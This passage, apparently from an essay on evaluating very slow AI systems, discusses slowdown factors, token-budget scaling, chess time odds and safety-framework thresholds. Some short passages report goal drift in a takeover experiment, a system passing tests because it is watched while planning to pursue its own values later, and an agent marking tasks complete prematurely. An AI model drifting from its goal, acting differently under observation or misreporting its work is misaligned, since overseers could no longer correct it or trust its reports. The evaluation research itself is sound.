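The slower speed gives people much more time to supervise. A ten-minute decision takes the system almost seven days, so its operators can check the facts, ask a lawyer and stop it if necessary. But the extra time helps mainly against mistakes visible in a single step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", so a reviewer could spend a week on every decision, approve them all and still miss the drift. Reviewers should also compare each decision with the original goal, preferably in its original wording, because the people who set it may have left.

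The system has to keep up with people who change quickly relative to it. At *s* = 1,000, one day of its own time is 2.7 years of real time, during which an organisation may get a new director, a law may change and half the donors may die or move away. If its operators revise their wishes once a year, the system receives a revision every 8.8 hours of its time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that θ never changes. A system built strictly on that assumption would treat the new wishes as further evidence about the old ones, and its estimate would end up somewhere between the two.

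The evaluator should test how the system handles two kinds of correction. The operator may say that the system misunderstood her, which means its earlier actions were wrong, or that she has changed her mind, which means they were right at the time. Dates on the messages help the system tell these apart, and it should recheck old instructions before acting on them.

The system may be unable to keep up with its operators' affairs without help. If a person needs an hour of reading a month to follow them, the system needs almost 42 days for the same reading, so it falls further behind every month. Someone has to write it a summary, and whoever writes the summary partly decides what the system learns about people's wishes.

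### Situations that no test contains

Soares retells a story about a program that learned to find tanks in photographs of woods. It did very well on photographs held back for testing, then failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, so the program had learned to judge brightness. Soares warns that teaching values carries the same risk, because people who forget something important when they write the training examples will probably forget it in the tests too. Running twenty copies reduces the effect of chance but doesn't solve this problem, because all of them have the same blind spot.

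Behaviour also varies between the situations researchers do test. Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank patients by whether they had insurance. Most models that had inherited drift in the investment fund setting now returned to their instructions, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. An evaluator with time to test only one setting would have reached a different verdict depending on which one they chose.

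A system might also behave well because it knows someone is watching. "Testing alone is not enough," Soares wrote, because a system that expects its operators to disapprove of its values has reason to pass the tests and pursue those values later. Looking inside the system might reveal this if anyone knew what to look for.

Even without these problems, a short record would be weak evidence. At *s* = 1,000, only three ten-minute decisions fit into three weeks, and a system with a 1% chance of abandoning its goal at each decision keeps its goal through all three 97% of the time. It keeps its goal through 500 decisions, which take nine and a half years, only 0.7% of the time.

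## Estimating full-speed ability and setting thresholds

The people who have to decide about a system at *s* = 1,000 may care less about the few decisions it makes in three weeks than about what it would do on a computer a thousand times faster. For tasks that stay the same while the system works, the evaluator can answer part of this now, because extra time has the same effect as extra speed. Let *P*(*t*) be the share of tasks that the system completes correctly within wall-clock time *t* on its present computer. If someone makes the system *f* times faster, the share it completes within the same time becomes

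*P*(*f* × *t*)

Three weeks of testing at a slowdown of *s* = 1,000 show what the system would do in its first 30 minutes at full speed. Measuring a full-speed week would take 19 years, so the evaluator has to extrapolate beyond the first half hour. Evaluators usually do this by plotting success against the time or computing budget and checking whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget.

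The evaluator needs only one long run of each task for this, since the time log lets anyone apply shorter limits afterwards. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in computer security, considers such comparisons the most credible because every budget applies to the same model and run. However, a system told its deadline may pace itself, so a run with a three-week deadline doesn't show how the system would have worked with three days.

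### Results from larger token budgets

The best evidence on larger budgets comes from ordinary, fast language models. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use, and this cap doesn't depend on the computer's speed. If running time is proportional to tokens, a model that runs 20 times slower uses a twentieth of the tokens in the same time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six models on five public benchmarks, with ten runs per task, and let the models submit new answers as often as they liked. In half of the runs, they told the models whether each answer was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

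| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
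| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and HealthBench show why the last column matters. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by just over a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely rose when the budget was multiplied by 625.

A slow system would probably gain somewhat less in ordinary use, because these results counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models found out whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

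In computer security, models with larger token budgets could also complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates how long people would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a test lasted just long enough for one of these models to use 50 million tokens, running the model 20 times slower would leave it only 2.5 million and cut its measured ability from about 14 hours to about 2. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

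The budget even affects how fast AI appears to progress. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

AISI also reports that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. For a system that produces tokens at a steady rate, this power is the slope *b* of its slowdown profile, so it would be about equally slow on tasks of all lengths or relatively faster on long ones. But in the same article, AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. From a minute to an hour, a thousand times as many tokens for sixty times as much work would mean a slope of about 1.7. AISI has not yet published the analysis behind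 these figures.

The difference matters for a system that is a thousand times slower than a person on a one-minute task. After a thousandfold speed-up, it would do a task that takes a person an hour in about 18 minutes if *b* is 0.7, but would need almost 18 hours if *b* is 1.7.

### Telling a plateau from a pause

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its growth over the last doubling of the budget amounts to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase:

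growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

If the score rises from 40% to 43% when the budget doubles, it is still growing by about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget.

With a very slow system, the evaluator would have too few answers to use this rule. Suppose the true growth is 10 points per tenfold increase and the evaluator has 20 tasks. The system then has about a 3% chance of solving each task in the last doubling, so there is a 54% chance that the evaluator would see no new successes. In that case the curve would look flat, even though a thousandfold speed-up might add 30 points.

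Even in a large sample of tasks, a plateau at lower reasoning budgets may not continue at higher ones. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 161 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. Its score rose by only 1.9 points from low to medium, then by 21.7 from medium to high. An evaluator who stopped at the medium budget would have badly underestimated it. GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points across the three budgets, so one model's curve does not reliably predict another's.

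A curve can also be flat because the system quit early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent ended 39 of 60 runs with budget remaining by marking its task as complete. One agent opened an input file with millions of entries, but its tool displayed only the beginning. The agent ignored the warning about this, answered 49 entries and stopped with almost 99% of its budget left. Running faster would have ended this run sooner without correcting the mistake.

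Models can also level off for opposite reasons. In the simulated attack on a company network, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the ability, while the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off at a high level. Evaluators should therefore look at where a curve flattens and what the agent was doing in the failed runs. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success in an attack benchmark rose with the budget, but that in a defence benchmark a larger budget often only led to more searches after the agent had missed the decisive clue. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget even on the attack benchmark.

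A rising curve is easier to interpret because the score at the largest budget is a lower bound. It is harder to tell how much further the curve will rise. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, success grew by roughly the same amount with every doubling of the token budget, and models needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. AISI still lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question.

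### FrontierMath Erdős

A benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems shows how much a verdict can depend on the cap. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time per conjecture.

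A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, after 15 and 16 hours. Four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved five in total.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
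| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |

A cap of $300 would have hidden Astra's ability to solve Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. But larger budgets didn't help everywhere. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The extra attempts also varied in budget and set-up, so they don't form a proper curve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Other methods could therefore solve some of the problems that Astra failed to solve.

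The benchmark caps both spending and hours, but only the cap on hours would penalize a system for being slow. Astra spent roughly $15 an hour, so it ran out of money long before it reached 72 hours. If the same model ran a thousand times slower at the same total cost, it would reach the 72-hour limit after doing the equivalent of 4.3 minutes of Astra's work. It would score zero, like the four models that failed at normal speed. A cap on money or tokens alone would let both versions do the same amount of work.

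Astra's six solutions of Problem 74 show how much one system's time on one problem can vary. The longest took almost four times as long as the shortest, so a test that bases its slowdown factor on a single run can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Astra is not an example of a slow human-level system, because nobody had solved these problems before and there is no human time to divide its time by.

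Lean can also make a system look slower at mathematics than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof, also of an Erdős conjecture, that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because an older result it relied on was missing from the Lean library. A slow system might find such a proof within the window and then spend years writing it in Lean. The evaluator should ask for the ordinary written proof first.

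### The same chess program with less computing

Chess programs provide a cleaner measurement, because researchers can slow a program down by a known factor and rate it against the full-speed version. Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its time, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), and in more detail a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He had the program play a copy with half as much time per move, then had that copy play one with half its time, and so on. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1997, had about 2,850.

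| Positions examined per move | Share of the full budget | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 1 | 3302 |
| 2.2 million | 1/8 | 3240 |
| 273,000 | 1/64 | 3030 |
| 68,000 | 1/256 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 1/1,024 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1/4,096 | 1903 |

With a thousandth of its usual computation per move, the program drops from far above Kasparov to well below him. By the Elo formula, it would score less than 1% of the points against the full-speed version. The slowed program regains its full strength when given a thousand times as long for each move, and *P*(*f* × *t*) is based on this equivalence.

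The curve also shows that extrapolating from small budgets can produce large errors. An evaluator who could test only the three smallest budgets would see the program gain 335 Elo points from one doubling and 201 from the next. If they assumed another 201 points for each of the next ten doublings, they would predict a rating of about 4,450, which is over a thousand points too high. Extrapolating from the budgets in *Claw-Eval* would have given an estimate that was too low. One chess program's curve also doesn't fit another's, since Houdini 3 began to flatten at about four times as many positions per move as Stockfish 8.

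Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC of the mid-1990s, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. Better software reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It could speed up a slow AI by a similar factor without new hardware, although the improved program might no longer be quite the same system.

### The dispute over time odds

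In chess, a player gives time odds by allowing the opponent more time. Commenters on Erdil (2024), *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, raised the question of whether a machine that wins only when given large time odds has human-level ability. One claimed that whenever AI had been able to do a task, it had done it far faster than people. If so, a slow human-level AI would be unprecedented.

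Erdil disagreed, arguing that chess programs on 1997 home computers could have matched the best players if given orders of magnitude more time. He said people hadn't called this a success because they only say AI can do a task once it beats people under ordinary conditions. The commenter replied that human players also improve with more time, and that they had stayed ahead of programs for longer in correspondence chess, where a move can take days. Home computers in 1997 also had very little memory, so a long search might have run out of space.

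Correspondence chess gives both sides more time, whereas the slowdown factor compares the machine's long thinking time with a person's normal thinking time. Erdil's example works under the second comparison, if memory allows. He put the home chess programs of 1997 at 2,400 to 2,500 Elo, about 350 to 450 points below Kasparov. Chess programmers often assume that doubling the thinking time adds about 70 points, so these programs would have needed 32 to 86 times as long as Kasparov to match him. If he took three minutes per move, they would have needed about one and a half to four and a half hours.

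This is a calculation, and nobody seems to have played such a match, but it suggests that slow human-level performance can exist for a while before anyone notices.

### Years to real time

If a system's speed grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches human speed after

years = log *s* / log *g*

| Growth in speed | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
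| Doubling every six months | 3.3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every two years | 13 years | 20 years | 40 years |

Hippke's benchmarks show how much faster an unchanged program runs on newer hardware. Stockfish 8 examines about 1,000 positions per second on a PC processor from 1989, 127,000 on one from 1999 and 71.5 million on one from 2021. Its speed doubled every 17 months in the first decade and every 29 months after that, or about every two years overall. At the overall rate, a system at *s* = 1,000 would take 20 years to reach human speed. Part of the later growth came from adding processor cores to each chip, which helps only programs that can divide their work.

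AI models can also get faster because newer models need fewer steps. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, with the largest reductions in computer security and medicine. They found no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A slow system would gain speed this way only if its developers replaced it with a newer model.

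Price is a poor measure of speed. A company can lower its price per token by processing more requests at once on each chip, while every customer waits as long as before. It can also charge more for quicker answers. The value of *g* used with the table should therefore come from repeated timings of the same task.

The table also assumes gradual growth. If a system is slow only because its makers run it on a few old processors, they could make it hundreds of times faster in a weekend by moving it to more and newer processors.

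### Where the estimate fails

Some steps must follow one another. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why chips that tick a billion times per second don't produce a billion thoughts. A typical language model needs about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row for every token, and each takes at least 100 microseconds on the chips Erdil considered if the chip is to work efficiently. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. More chips can serve more users, but each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that requires 10 million tokens in sequence would take 2.3 days at that rate, however many chips the owner bought. (A commenter who works on AI chips thought that special hardware could be about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil called the argument quite speculative.)

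Too little memory can prevent a system from running at all. Hippke kept memory constant in his chess experiment, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines, and noted that old 32-bit processors can't use more than 4 gigabytes. A system with too little memory may also run slowly because it keeps fetching data from a disk. Adding enough memory could then make it much faster, even if faster processors had made almost no difference.

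Speeding up a system does not shorten the time it spends waiting for the outside world. Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, 60 of which are spent waiting for experiments. A system at *s* = 1,000 needs 40,000 hours to think and the same 60 to wait. A thousandfold speed-up reduces the total to 100 hours. A further thousandfold speed-up saves only another 40 hours, because the experiments still take 60. Forecasts for systems much faster than people therefore need a separate estimate of waiting time.

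Finally, *P*(*f* × *t*) doesn't hold for tasks that change while the system thinks, such as the slowed games, so paused tests give only a rough idea of how a faster system would do on these tasks.

### Ability thresholds and pace thresholds

AI companies have published frameworks that set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are based on what a model can do, and others on how much it speeds up work or what effects it has already had. For AI research, the type of threshold determines whether a slow system meets it. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

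| Threshold for AI research | Concerns | Would a human-quality researcher at *s* = 1,000 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: as much help as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Present effect | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Ability | No, since it is only as good as a person |
| OpenAI, Critical (alternative): a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Pace | No |
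| Anthropic: full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | Ability | Yes, if time doesn't count |
| Anthropic: two years of progress in one | Pace | No |
| Google DeepMind: able to automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Ability and cost | Perhaps, if its work is cheap enough |
| Google DeepMind: has already made AI progress much faster | Present effect | No |

An AI researcher at *s* = 1,000 does 8.8 hours of work in a year. Adding one to a laboratory with hundreds of employees would have no visible effect on its progress, let alone produce the sustained twofold acceleration that Anthropic uses as a yardstick. A thousand copies running day and night would together work about as many hours per week as four full-time researchers, but they still might not contribute much, because each copy would need almost three months to finish a two-hour task.

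The thresholds for weapons and computer attacks mostly concern ability. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches a threshold if it can help a novice make a known biological weapon, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework sets no limit on how long the model may take. A slow system could reach such a threshold, but a three-week test would rarely show it.

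There is a good argument for basing thresholds on the pace of a laboratory's research. Such thresholds track the danger that exists now, since a laboratory that progresses no faster than before is not about to lose control of its research, however clever its slowest model is. Strict safeguards are expensive, and a company that applied them to a harmless model might have less money and attention for dangerous ones. Companies also ultimately want to know about pace, and test scores are only a proxy for it.

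Such thresholds may give no warning before a speed-up, depending on how it happens. Suppose people's and AI systems' contributions to research simply add up, and the company first notices the AI when it has made progress 10% faster. Progress will be twice as fast once the AI contributes ten times as much as it did then. That takes another 3.3 years if the AI's speed doubles every year, or one year if its speed grows tenfold every year. A company could use that time to prepare. But if someone moves the system to a computer a thousand times faster, its contribution could jump from too small to notice to larger than people's, and the safeguards would have to be ready the same day.

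A company can avoid this by keeping the pace threshold and adding an ability threshold that leaves out time. A model that reaches only the ability threshold could run with ordinary safeguards on its present hardware. The company would protect the stored model against theft, since a thief might have faster computers, and would have to approve any large speed-up in advance. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar rule for training, which required a new assessment when a model's *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown fourfold. With a fourfold rule for speed, the company would test a system five times as it sped up from *s* = 1,000 to real time.

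### Actual testing windows

An ability threshold helps only if the test lasts long enough for a slow system to reach it. Existing tests have time limits at several levels, and even the generous limits give a slow system very little time to work.

McFadyen and colleagues allowed a model 90 minutes for each response and repeated any run that exceeded this. They give 3.3 hours per task as the longest usual limit for TerminalBench. METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models, received early versions of OpenAI's o3 three weeks before its release in April 2025. That same month, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had been given six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but that some now had only days. The last two columns of the table are calculated.

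| Limit | Wall-clock time | Human-equivalent time at *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 90 minutes | 54 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| One TerminalBench task | 3.3 hours | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| One Erdős problem | 72 hours | 43 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| METR's access to o3 | 3 weeks | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Testing of GPT-4 | 6 months | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |

Six months would be enough for a working week's project at *s* = 100, or an afternoon's work at *s* = 1,000. But the shortest limit applies first, so a slow system that thinks for more than 90 minutes before responding would always hit the limit in the first row. An automatic retry would only restart it from the beginning.

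### A model report

In a March 2026 article, AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because its budget was too small. Reports on very slow systems need this even more. In the invented example below, forty copies of a system each worked for three weeks on one programming task. Ten of the tasks take a person 1 minute, ten take 5 minutes, ten take 20 minutes and ten take 60 minutes.

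| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | *s* = 1,000 on one-minute programming tasks, excluding time in the queue |
| Slowdown profile | *b* = 1.1, so about 1,350 times slower than a person on a 20-minute task; rests on tasks of up to 20 minutes |
| Longest task finished correctly | 20 minutes of human time, after 19 days |
| Budgets tried | 6 of 40 tasks solved after one day, 14 after five days, 19 after ten and a half, 23 after 21 |
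| Plateau | None: the last doubling added 10 points |
| Estimate at a thousandfold speed | At least 23 of 40 such tasks within 30 minutes |
| Limits in force | 21 days per task; no limit on single responses, tokens or cost |
| Not observable | Hour-long tasks (none of ten finished), whole projects, goal drift beyond a few decisions, live conversation |
| Test again | After a fourfold speed-up, and before any move to much faster hardware |

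The evaluator can calculate the last entry from the slowdown profile. At *b* = 1.1, an hour-long task would take this system about 63 days. After a fourfold speed-up it would take 16 days, so most of the hour-long tasks should finish within three weeks. A 40-hour project would need a speed-up of about 170 times to finish in that time. If speed doubled every year, the first repeat would come after two years and a test with 40-hour projects after more than seven. The slope is uncertain for tasks longer than 20 minutes, so the evaluator should also use the results of the first repeat to correct the date of the second.
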